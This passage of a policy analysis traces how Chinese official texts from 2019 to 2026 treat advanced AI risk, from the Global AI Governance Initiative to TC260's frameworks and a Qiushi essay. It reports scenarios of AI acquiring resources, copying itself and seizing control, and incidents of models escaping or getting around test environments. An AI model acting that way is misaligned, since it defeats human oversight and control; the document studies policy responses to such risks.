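Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure and trade projects abroad. Chinese foreign ministry officials presented it the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Concordia AI called it the most comprehensive document China had issued on international AI governance. The initiative is a set of non-binding proposals to other countries.

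Its wording is very close to that of the Governance Principles. The table below compares the committee's 2019 Chinese text with the foreign ministry's 2023 Chinese text.

| Meaning | Governance Principles, 2019 | Initiative, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the goal of increasing humanity's common well-being | 以增进人类共同福祉为目标 | 以增进人类共同福祉为目标 | None |
| On condition of keeping society safe and respecting the rights and interests of humankind | 以保障社会安全、尊重人类权益为前提 | 以保障社会安全、尊重人类权益为前提 | None |
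| Ensure that AI always develops in a beneficial direction | 确保人工智能始终朝着有利于人类的方向发展 | 确保人工智能始终朝着有利于人类文明进步的方向发展 | Adds the progress of civilisation |
| Auditable, supervisable, traceable, trustworthy | 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 | 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 | None |
| Oppose the theft, tampering and leaking of personal data | 反对任何窃取、篡改、泄露 | 反对窃取、篡改、泄露 | Drops "any" |

The first three rows form a single sentence in the Initiative. The first two parts come from the first Governance Principle, on harmony and human-friendliness, where each follows the word "should". The third part is the clause's ending plus four characters, 文明进步 ("progress of civilisation"), which also appear in the first principle. The wording of the whole sentence therefore comes from the 2019 document, except for a few linking words and a call to put people first.

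The ending follows the request for research and foresight in the 2019 text, but in the Initiative it follows references to the common good, social safety and respect for people's interests. The drafters moved it from a sentence about future risk to one about values, without carrying over the mention of risk.

The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, loosens the sentence further. It says countries should respect these values "so that" AI always develops in a way that benefits human civilisation, while the Chinese version uses "ensure", as the 2019 clause does. The English also translates the safety of society as "social security", which could make readers think of pensions and welfare payments.

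The Initiative also includes agile governance, but in less detail than the 2019 principles. It lists agile governance alongside a system for testing AI by level of risk, different rules for different kinds of AI, and a quick response to problems. The 2022 position paper had already paired agile governance with tiered rules. Officials now used the term mainly for sorting and managing risks, and no longer connected it with research on what AI might become.

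The Initiative's phrase on human control, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, is identical to the one in the Ethical Norms. The Initiative gives this duty to the organisations that research and develop AI. Xi used the same phrase in 2026.

Other details suggest that the drafters drew on both of the committee's documents, or on later texts that had copied them. In 2021 the committee added "verifiable" and "predictable" to the list in the fourth row, but the Initiative has only the original four qualities. The Ethical Norms call for respect for *renquan* (human rights), but the Initiative uses the 2019 expression, *renlei quanyi*. This shared wording does not show who wrote the Initiative or whether the clause affected Chinese policy.

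The Initiative does not repeat the call to research more advanced AI, and it does not mention AGI, superintelligence or any other kind of AI beyond present systems. In the closest passage, it calls on countries to follow technological progress closely, assess risks and share good practice. Governments could take this to include studying future systems, but they could also do all of it while considering only existing AI. The omission is more noticeable because the introduction describes the risks of AI as hard to know in advance, which would be a good reason to call for foresight.

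The drafters may have left out more advanced AI because the Initiative had other purposes. Much of it is about equal access to AI, respect for national sovereignty and opposition to countries that block others' technology. Developing countries were a main audience, and a warning about AI more powerful than anything they had would have done little to support that message. Members of the Governance Committee did address the subject when they wrote in their own names. In the same month, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi co-wrote an article with 22 others on the dangers of future autonomous systems. Concordia AI summarises the article.

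The Initiative remained China's stated position, and China (2025) submitted it again to a United Nations panel on science and technology in November 2025. China's submission to the UN on military AI, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, repeats the clause's ending in slightly different words, as AI that always develops in the direction of human civilisation's progress. Under agile governance, it calls for "forward-looking" study and judgement of risks, again combining foresight with agile governance, but for weapons and other military uses.

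### China's signature at Bletchley

Two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, China attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It joined 27 other countries and the European Union in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration is about "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models, and some specialised ones, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time.

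Unlike the clause, this definition includes a point of comparison. The signatories also warned of deliberate misuse and unintended "issues of control", in which a system does not do what people intend, and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention AGI, superintelligence or human extinction.

China thereby endorsed a more detailed statement very similar to the clause. The signatories called a deeper understanding of these "potential risks" especially urgent and agreed to keep updating it as AI becomes more capable. They also resolved to continue research on frontier AI safety so that the technology can benefit everyone. They said developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, through testing and other measures.

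The declaration is not binding and lets each country set its own policies according to national circumstances. China was also one of many signatories to a common text. Its signature is therefore good evidence that Beijing could accept official language about catastrophic risk, but weaker evidence that it would have chosen such language itself.

China's own statements at the summit followed the Initiative. The vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the opening session that China would develop AI on condition of "ensuring social security and respecting the rights and interests of humanity", according to a Reuters report in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). This wording derives from the first Governance Principle. He also called for AI that "always remains under human control".

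Chinese state media reported the signature, and Global Times put it in the headline *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023). But in Xinhua's first-day report, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation spoke of cooperation, equal weight for development and security, and a larger role for developing countries. The report mentions neither catastrophic harm nor research on more capable AI.

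## Loss of control in Chinese official documents, 2024–2026

In September 2024, less than a year after the Bletchley summit, a Chinese standards committee set out its own scenario of how AI might escape human control, in which AI gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for power. By November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal had published a warning of a threat to human survival. The 2019 clause had mentioned only "potential risks". The later documents describe the danger far more specifically, but they are less specific about what anyone must do about it, and none of them is a law.

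### The scenario of September 2024

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. On 9 September 2024 it released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. The last risk listed in the official English text is "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". Such AI might acquire external resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to "seize control from humans".

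A Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), dates China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario to this document. The date is right for a full scenario, but parts of it had appeared earlier. In 2023, China's ambassador told the United Nations Security Council that risks beyond human control must not occur, but did not describe them. According to *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), a talk by a member of Concordia AI, TC260 advised providers of generative AI in February 2024 to pay close attention to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and self-modification. This advice listed abilities to watch for but did not describe a contest for control. When the committee began to turn the February document into a national standard, the first draft did not specify long-term risks.

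The Chinese wording of the September scenario seems slightly more cautious than the English. According to Reuters, the Chinese text says such a development cannot be ruled out, while the English text says "there is a risk".

The drafters did not explain how one step leads to the next. AI safety researchers usually reason that more money and computing power make almost any goal easier to reach, that spare copies let a system survive being switched off, and that power over people removes an obstacle. Self-awareness does not fit this reasoning, because a system could do all these things without inner experience. Including it makes the scenario easier for sceptics to dismiss.

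The countermeasure addresses only part of the scenario. An appended table matches each risk with a technical response, and for uncontrollable AI the response is emergency management and control measures for systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. These measures could help if the AI were running a power grid, but they would not cover a system still in a developer's laboratory, where a much more capable model would first exist.

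Some of TC260's other recommendations are relevant to loss of control but do not mention it. TC260 recommended registering AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, and it asked developers for reliable "alignment algorithms". It also asked users in key sectors to keep AI under human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative had given that duty to the organisations that develop AI, which are better able to carry it out.

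Under the heading of agile governance, the committee undertook to track trends in AI research, follow how risks evolve and adjust its measures quickly. The 2019 clause called for similar continuing study under the same heading. But the framework places the loss-of-control scenario elsewhere, among ethical risks such as discrimination and changing attitudes to work.

Two months earlier, in July 2024, a plenum of the party's Central Committee had proposed oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Ng reports that official study materials, which Xi Jinping co-edited, called for forward-looking prevention and grouped AI safety with biological security and natural disasters. These materials had much more political weight than a standards committee's framework, but in Ng's account they cover AI safety in general, not AI that seizes control.

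### A sudden leap in intelligence

TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. It added a new first step to the scenario, in which AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond anyone's expectation. AI might then acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, China Daily).

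The addition makes foresight both more necessary and more difficult. If AI improves quickly but steadily, regulators have some time to notice problems and respond. After a sudden leap they might have none, and a safety test from the week before would reveal little about the new system. The quoted passage doesn't give a cause for the leap, but one possibility is recursive self-improvement, which the Asilomar principles cover. In July 2025, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

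The drafters also added a governance principle, which Reuters translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said it was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the core aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Both are experts' interpretations, although the regulator chose to publish Wang's.

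*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix in version 2.0 that calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker cuts a system off when it crosses a set limit, and one-click control lets a person stop it at once. Both would be much more useful against a system misbehaving in one place than against one that had already copied itself elsewhere, as the AI in the framework's scenario does.

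The drafters also came closer than the 2019 committee to a measure of how advanced an AI system is. Version 2.0 calls for grading risks by a system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project on Chinese standards, lists five grades, from low to extremely serious. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather general, and the drafters left each sector's regulators to adapt it. Still, an official who uses it has to judge how capable a system is, which the 2019 clause never required.

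The framework is a technical document of the standards committee, according to the regulator's announcement, which is translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Nobody can be fined for ignoring it, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards were in force by October 2025.

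The standards that Sheehan and Singer mention as finished cover labels for AI-generated content. Control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, so quick progress on labels is poor evidence that rules on loss of control will follow as fast. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that technical standards plans in early 2025 included the risks of frontier AI. Binding law changed less. China's revised Cybersecurity Law now has a clause on AI that creates no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

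### The Action Plan and the guidelines on agents

In July 2025, between the two versions of the framework, the Global AI Governance Action Plan appeared on the State Council's website. Its introduction, as translated by the newsletter Sinocism, mentions "unprecedented risks and challenges" but does not describe them. The plan calls on governments, companies and others to take "concrete and effective actions" based on six principles, including respect for sovereignty, a focus on development, and safety and controllability.

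The plan's first five points cover seizing AI's opportunities, promoting innovation, bringing AI into industry, building digital infrastructure and sharing open-source technology. Under innovation, the plan encourages "bold experimentation and exploration". Like the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it is a proposal to other countries and has no legal force. Two months later, version 2.0, written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, described AI that competes with humanity for control. The plan's vaguer language therefore probably reflects its foreign audience rather than ignorance of the risk.

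On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines rank above a technical framework because three government bodies issued them, but they are policy guidance, not a statute.

According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The listed risks include data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a system learns from, and "operational loss of control". In Sinocism's translation of an interview, an official of the regulator said that agents' high autonomy and wide permissions had brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over behaviour.

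Loss of control has a narrower meaning in the guidelines than in the framework. It covers an agent that makes a payment nobody approved, even if the agent isn't seeking power over people. The two problems are still related, because a company that can detect and reverse an unauthorised payment has some of the tools it would need to control a more capable system, provided that the system doesn't hide what it is doing.

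In 2019, agents of this kind were part of the "more advanced AI of the future" that the clause covered. By 2026 they were products, and the authorities treated them as such in the guidelines. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, this was the first time China systematically treated agents as something to govern in their own right.

The policy also promoted agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) connects the document with "AI plus", the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy. The target is more than 70% penetration for new smart devices and agents by 2027, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of reporting by the business magazine Caixin. The three agencies therefore wanted much wider use of agents within about a year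 and a half, while developers were still improving ways to stop them.

### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that People's Daily printed in full. The second of his four points was to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is safe and controllable. He asked for close attention to the risks that AI itself contains and those that follow from its use, and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The point includes these words:

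确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI is always under human control")

The phrase matches the one in the Governance Committee's Ethical Norms of 2021 character for character. Xi returned to the subject near the end, saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve "measures to prevent loss of control" (防范失控的措施). In the same sentence, he said that the direction of benefiting humankind must be set correctly. The 2019 clause also ends with AI's direction and its benefit to humankind, but it calls for research where Xi called for preventive measures.

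He did not describe how AI might escape control or mention AGI, superintelligence or human survival, so the speech is less specific than either version of the framework. It matters because officials are expected to follow a speech by the party's general secretary, even though it is not law. When TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework soon afterwards, on 14 September 2026, it named the heading of Xi's second point, 强化风险意识、确保安全可控, as a guiding principle, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

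The public presentation of version 3.0 dealt mostly with practical matters. The state broadcaster CNR's report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) says the new version puts more emphasis on matching the strength of measures to the grade of risk and calls on companies to build safety into each stage from design to withdrawal. The report does not mention loss of control. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, acknowledged that China still needed routine professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Without such tests, regulators can't easily tell whether a developer has a model under control.

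The chair of the Shanghai conference also issued a statement, which People's Daily printed beside the speech. One sentence covers agile governance, human control and a graded system of management. The chair asks the world's leading AI companies to be prudent in research and development, fit their large models with the necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. This is a more direct request to developers than anything in the clause. But the danger described in that paragraph is to computer networks, power, finance and transport, and the statement gives no test for what counts as "prudent".

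### The essay in Qiushi

The strongest language appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the theory journal of the party's Central Committee. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint (已有脱离人类约束的迹象). The article added that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that major risks to human survival might even follow.

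Qing Yuan goes beyond the earlier documents on each of these points. In 2024 and 2025 TC260 placed uncontrollable AI in the future, but Qing Yuan reports signs of it in existing models. What version 2.0 called a "leap" is here an "intelligence explosion", a term from the literature on superintelligence for AI improving itself faster and faster. The danger comes from the system's goals, which need not involve self-awareness.

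The essay also uses *yupan* ("judge in advance"), a word that appears in the committee's clause. Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, and that traditional assessment methods can hardly judge the limits of their abilities in advance. *Yupan* is an ordinary word, so its use here is not evidence that Qing Yuan borrowed from the clause. But Qing Yuan's claim about assessment poses a serious difficulty for the clause, because the committee had assumed that people could foresee the risks of more advanced AI if they kept studying it.

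The byline gives only the name Qing Yuan (青原), without a post or an institution. The author's identity is not public, but this may be a pen name for collective work, which is common in Party publications. On 27 November the journal's website ran a shortened version under the name of one of its own columns. It left the passage on human survival unchanged, so the editors were evidently comfortable with it.

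Publication in Qiushi means that the view is acceptable within the party and that officials are likely to read it. The essay is not a Central Committee decision, and no agency has to act on it. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet.

The warning is a single sentence in a long essay, and may be a small part of what readers remember. It comes at the end of a paragraph on forged videos, attacks on water and electricity networks, and military AI. Most of the essay is about the gap between rich and poor countries, slow negotiations and rivalry between states.

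Its proposals are also cautious. Qing Yuan wants countries to develop and share tools for detecting risks, use AI for monitoring and emergency response, and draw safety "red lines", which the essay does not define. Because rival countries do not trust each other, it recommends that they begin with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it postpones dealing with the gravest risk in the essay, an intelligence explosion, which might happen before trust develops.

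### The documents beside the clause

| Document | Issuing body | Legal force | Risk named | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clause, June 2019 | Governance Committee, under the science ministry | None | "Potential risks" of more advanced AI | Continuing research and foresight |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | TC260, under the internet regulator | None; technical guidance | AI that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power | Emergency controls in key sectors |
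| Action Plan, July 2025 | Published by the Chinese government | None; proposal to other countries | "Unprecedented risks", not described in the introduction | Joint action on six principles, including controllability |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260 and the emergency response centre | None; technical guidance | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers |
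| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Internet regulator, planning commission and industry ministry | Policy guidance, not a statute | Operational loss of control | Ability to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Xi, as president | Political direction, not law | Loss of control, not described | Laws, monitoring, warning, emergency response |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260, under the internet regulator | None; technical guidance | Updated categories of risk | Measures that match the grade of risk |
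| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | Journal of the party's Central Committee | None | Frontier models escaping constraint; threat to human survival | Shared safety tools, red lines, gradual cooperation |

Of these texts, only the 2019 clause mainly calls for research on AI that does not exist yet. Later drafters described the danger and asked for controls, monitoring and emergency plans. This is progress in so far as a circuit breaker, unlike a research report, can stop a system. But nobody knows how to build a reliable circuit breaker for the AI in the framework's scenario, so the research that the committee requested in 2019 is still necessary.

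The vocabulary of the eight texts changed much more than their legal force. A developer in China could train a model far more capable than any existing one without incurring a penalty under any of them. Officials can influence companies in other ways, including through registration rules for public AI services, but they have used these mainly to regulate content and data.

### Rapid development and foreign blame

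China's leaders remained eager for AI even as their warnings about it grew stronger. Xi's first point in Shanghai was innovation, and he said the core industries of China's "smart economy" were already worth more than a trillion yuan. The State Council's 2017 plan had set that figure as the 2030 target for the core AI industry, although the two categories may not be identical. Xi also compared AI to a *qianlima*, the legendary horse that covers a thousand *li* in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. China's ambassador had compared it to a runaway wild horse in 2023.

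Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave more weight to the opportunities of development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice. They also thought that detailed work on countermeasures might be adding substance to talk of safety that had been mostly symbolic. A Chinese think tank with ties to the state expresses less concern than the framework does. It accepts that AGI could escape control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Under the Asilomar rule of expected impact, low probability alone would not justify that ranking.

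In September 2026 Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said that calls to slow AI down from Anthropic, a leading US developer, were a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. The suspicion is understandable, because a general slowdown would help whoever is ahead, but it does not answer the argument that developers may be moving too fast to keep control of their systems.

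Qiushi's website had published a fuller statement of the official position in July, in a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI's possible loss of control?"). It discusses an incident in which an American company's models escaped a test environment. The commentary explains that a capable system with a single goal could do great harm without malice, and that hundreds of harmless-looking steps can add up to something its designers never imagined. It quotes a well-known sceptic but sides with the growing number of people who regard loss of control as a real risk.

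Zhong's remedy is to speed up AI governance while developing the technology, and "by no means" to refuse to develop or use it. The commentary blames US policy, which it says leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety, and treats the incident as proof. It also criticises the European Union for rules so strict that they hold back innovation, and presents China's approach as the sensible middle.

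Other officials also described the danger as coming from abroad. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Qing Yuan accused "certain countries" of turning AI into a tool of rivalry through export controls and exclusive clubs, and blamed them for the lack of joint work on assessing risks.

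This argument has some basis, since the best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models and the strongest systems came from American companies. But in August a leading Chinese model got around a British testing environment, according to The Straits Times, so the problem does not depend on American policy. Concordia AI reported that one of China's top seven leaders had also warned against unrestrained competition in AI, at Davos in early 2025. Yet neither Xi in Shanghai nor Qing Yuan in Qiushi asked developers in any country to slow down.

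## Whether the clause influenced later Chinese positions

Chinese official bodies began to describe loss of control in detail about five years after the Governance Committee wrote the clause, but that timing does not show that the clause influenced them. Evidence of influence could include later drafters citing the clause or reusing its wording, or the same people or office being behind the later texts. There should also be some reason to think that a later text would have been different without the clause. This matters most, because officials can quote a sentence for decoration, and people who write two similar texts may simply have held the same opinion both times.

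Most of these tests give little evidence that the clause influenced later Chinese positions. Chinese diplomats reused its closing words but not its request for research, and the strongest link between the clause and the later warnings is a handful of people connected to both.

### Citations and wording

The committee's 2021 Ethical Norms cites the Governance Principles as a whole. No later official text, speech or standard appears to cite the clause itself or quote it in full. This is weak evidence that the clause had no influence, since much Chinese policy work never becomes public and officials seldom name the source of a phrase.

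Xue Lan, the committee's chair, did not mention the clause when Senator Bernie Sanders asked what China was doing to regulate the existential risks of AI. Xue and Zeng Yi were speaking at a public meeting on those risks, which Sanders had called on Capitol Hill at the end of April 2026. Xue's institute at Tsinghua published his answer in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He first listed "a set of governance principles to provide guidelines", presumably those of 2019, and then the country's data and cybersecurity laws, its rules on generative AI and its companies' voluntary commitments.

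Earlier in the same answer, Xue had said that under agile governance, governments should act quickly even if their rules still have gaps, and should work with companies rather than against them. He also said they should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public. He did not mention the study of future AI, which his committee had put under agile governance in 2019.

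The clause's ending had more influence. The Global AI Governance Initiative reused it in 2023, and would probably have been worded differently without the 2019 sentence. But the clause affected only the phrasing of this later Chinese position. The borrowed words say that AI should develop in a good direction, and China's commitments would have been the same if the Initiative had put this differently.

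The committee's 2021 norms had more effect than the clause. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, notes that the top leadership endorsed the norms' call for human control of AI through the Initiative. The clause's request for research and foresight received no similar endorsement.

### The members after 2019

Zeng became the most outspoken of the seven members. He briefed the United Nations Security Council in 2023, joined the UN's advisory body on AI and sat on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. In 2023 he also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and a declaration that the risk of extinction from AI deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), a commentary from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which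 Zeng directs, argued that the aim of both statements was "steady and healthy development", although some readers took them as attempts to hold AI back.

On 9 January 2026 People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a conversation between Zeng and one of its commentators about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. China Daily published English excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng describes AGI as a tool with broad uses, but superintelligence as something like a living being whose thoughts people may not be able to follow. He says that if its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could make the difference catastrophic.

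He expects that the current method of teaching AI human values, training it on people's feedback, will probably fail with superintelligence. He would prefer a system that develops its own empathy and moral intuition. He also thinks it is better to "slow down a bit" than to end up in a situation humanity cannot reverse.

In the interview, published in the party's own newspaper, Zeng, the member most likely to have proposed the clause, named the subject that the committee had left unnamed in 2019. But an interview does not set policy, and Xi did not take up the call for a slower pace in his speech six months later. In the excerpts, Zeng refers to the Global AI Governance Initiative but not to the 2019 principles.

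Xue's warnings also grew stronger. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote in *Science*, contains much of what the clause lacks. It recommends that policies take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and that governments be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Chinese officials have not adopted such triggers.

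In July 2026 Xue told People's Daily that loss of control was the most worrying type of AI risk. According to the translation in the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), he said that advance preparation was essential because past experience would not solve new problems. He also warned of AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers, which he called "a stage that must be avoided". The clause is based on the same idea of judging risks in advance, but Xue credited Xi with the foresight and did not mention the committee's text. An expert speaking to the party's newspaper could hardly do otherwise, so the omission is only weak evidence that the clause did not influence him.

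Huang Tiejun went on to head the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to the newsletter Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* In June 2023 the academy held a full-day forum on the safety of frontier AI with leading Chinese and Western scientists. In a 2021 paper on AGI, Huang and his co-author Gao Wen argued that an intelligence explosion would inevitably end in catastrophe without sufficient countermeasures. Sheehan writes that, as of 2024, Gao was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. That session took place in 2018, so Gao cannot have presented the paper's argument there.

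Zhou Bowen moved from JD.com to the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory as its director. In his first public appearance in that post, in July 2024, he called for an urgent shift of AI research towards safety. A year later the laboratory published a strategy for reducing risks and the results of tests on frontier models, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

These careers do not show that work on the clause changed anyone's mind. Zeng was already recommending plans for superintelligence before the committee existed. Nothing connects Zhou with the wording of the clause, and he may have formed his views later, when he began running a laboratory that builds large models.

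### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 the institutions of all four men joined the new China AI Safety and Development Association, a consortium of eight existing institutions. At an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, Xue introduced it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* found no clear indication that the association was a formal government office.

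Five of the eight founding institutions have ties to members of the 2019 committee:

| Committee member | Founding institution of the association |
|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University |
| Zeng Yi | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory |

A document from the launch comes closer to the clause's purpose than most official texts. The organisers encourage countries to spend more on safety research, and they ask for early warning of AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. (The English version has "early warning thresholds", but the Chinese has no word for "thresholds".) They also want the world to understand the most advanced systems that may exist. However, they use *xianjin* for "advanced", where the clause uses *gaoji*, and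 they repeat none of the clause's distinctive phrases. In the opening lines, they credit intergovernmental summits and joint statements by scientists.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest study of the association, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and press reports. It concludes that this group "may be influencing the thinking of China's leadership". Its main evidence is a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

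It is reasonable to infer that the association influenced the Politburo session, but the inference depends on timing and a general similarity of ideas. The session came two months after the association's launch in Paris, and the party leadership had already called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024. Singer and colleagues do not identify any adviser who passed an idea from the association to the Politburo, and they regard the association's views as a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

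In mid-2025 the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. The British institute, by contrast, had begun with £50 million a year. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supported it mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

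The group is also not the only one that speaks for China. In February 2026, the UN named 40 candidates for its scientific panel on AI. *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026) identifies two Chinese scientists among them, and neither is Zeng or Xue.

The 2025 group was also distinct from the 2019 committee. Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped to build the association, and only Xue and Zeng had been on the committee. The other two were Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Xi once sent Yao a public letter of praise. If China's leaders listen to anyone in the group, it may well be Yao or Fu.

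### Two branches of government

The committee that issued the 2019 principles worked under the science ministry, while the detailed loss-of-control scenarios of 2024 and 2025 came from TC260, the standards committee under the internet regulator. That regulator also issued China's first binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The science ministry kept its role in ethics reviews but did not turn AI risks into technical standards.

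A 2019 TC260 white paper raised the possibility that autonomy could lead algorithms to improve themselves. This concern is more specific than anything in the clause, so TC260's drafters did not need the science ministry's text to take up the subject.

Wang Yingchun, who explained version 2.0 of TC260's framework on the regulator's website, works at the laboratory Zhou directs. The regulator therefore probably listened to the laboratory in 2025, but this does not link the framework to the 2019 clause.

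The Governance Committee still exists in name. Fudan University's biography *Xue Lan* (July 2026) lists Xue as the committee's director, and Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026) calls him its chair. The committee has no known major publication since the 2021 norms, but it may still give advice in private. Xue has another route to the government, since he is a counsellor of the State Council, according to the World Economic Forum's *Xue Lan*.

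### How specialists tell the history

Specialists who explain China's growing concern about advanced AI generally don't mention the clause. Sheehan identifies the 2021 norms as the "first hint" of frontier AI safety in Chinese policy. Singer and colleagues also point to the 2021 norms, although they trace the scientists' concern back to the late 2010s and mention a separate set of principles that Fu Ying led in 2019. MIRI dates China's willingness to cooperate on AI governance from the 2017 plan, then quotes statements from 2023 onwards.

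Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI gave a similar account in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Her summary of the evidence covered the rules on generative AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative, technical research and the views of experts, but not the clause. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published a report, 超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对 ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"). Its appendix of AI ethics texts also omits the clause, because the list starts in 2020.

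If the clause counts as a hint, Sheehan's date is two years late. But Sheehan was looking for specific concerns, and the demand that AI stay under human control is more specific than a reference to "potential risks". Specialists could also easily overlook the clause, because a search for "AGI", "superintelligence" or "loss of control" would not find it.

Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people for a history of exactly this subject, and their account does not mention the clause. This omission is some evidence that the interviewees did not see the clause as a turning point, since it would probably have appeared in the account if they had.

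### Other causes

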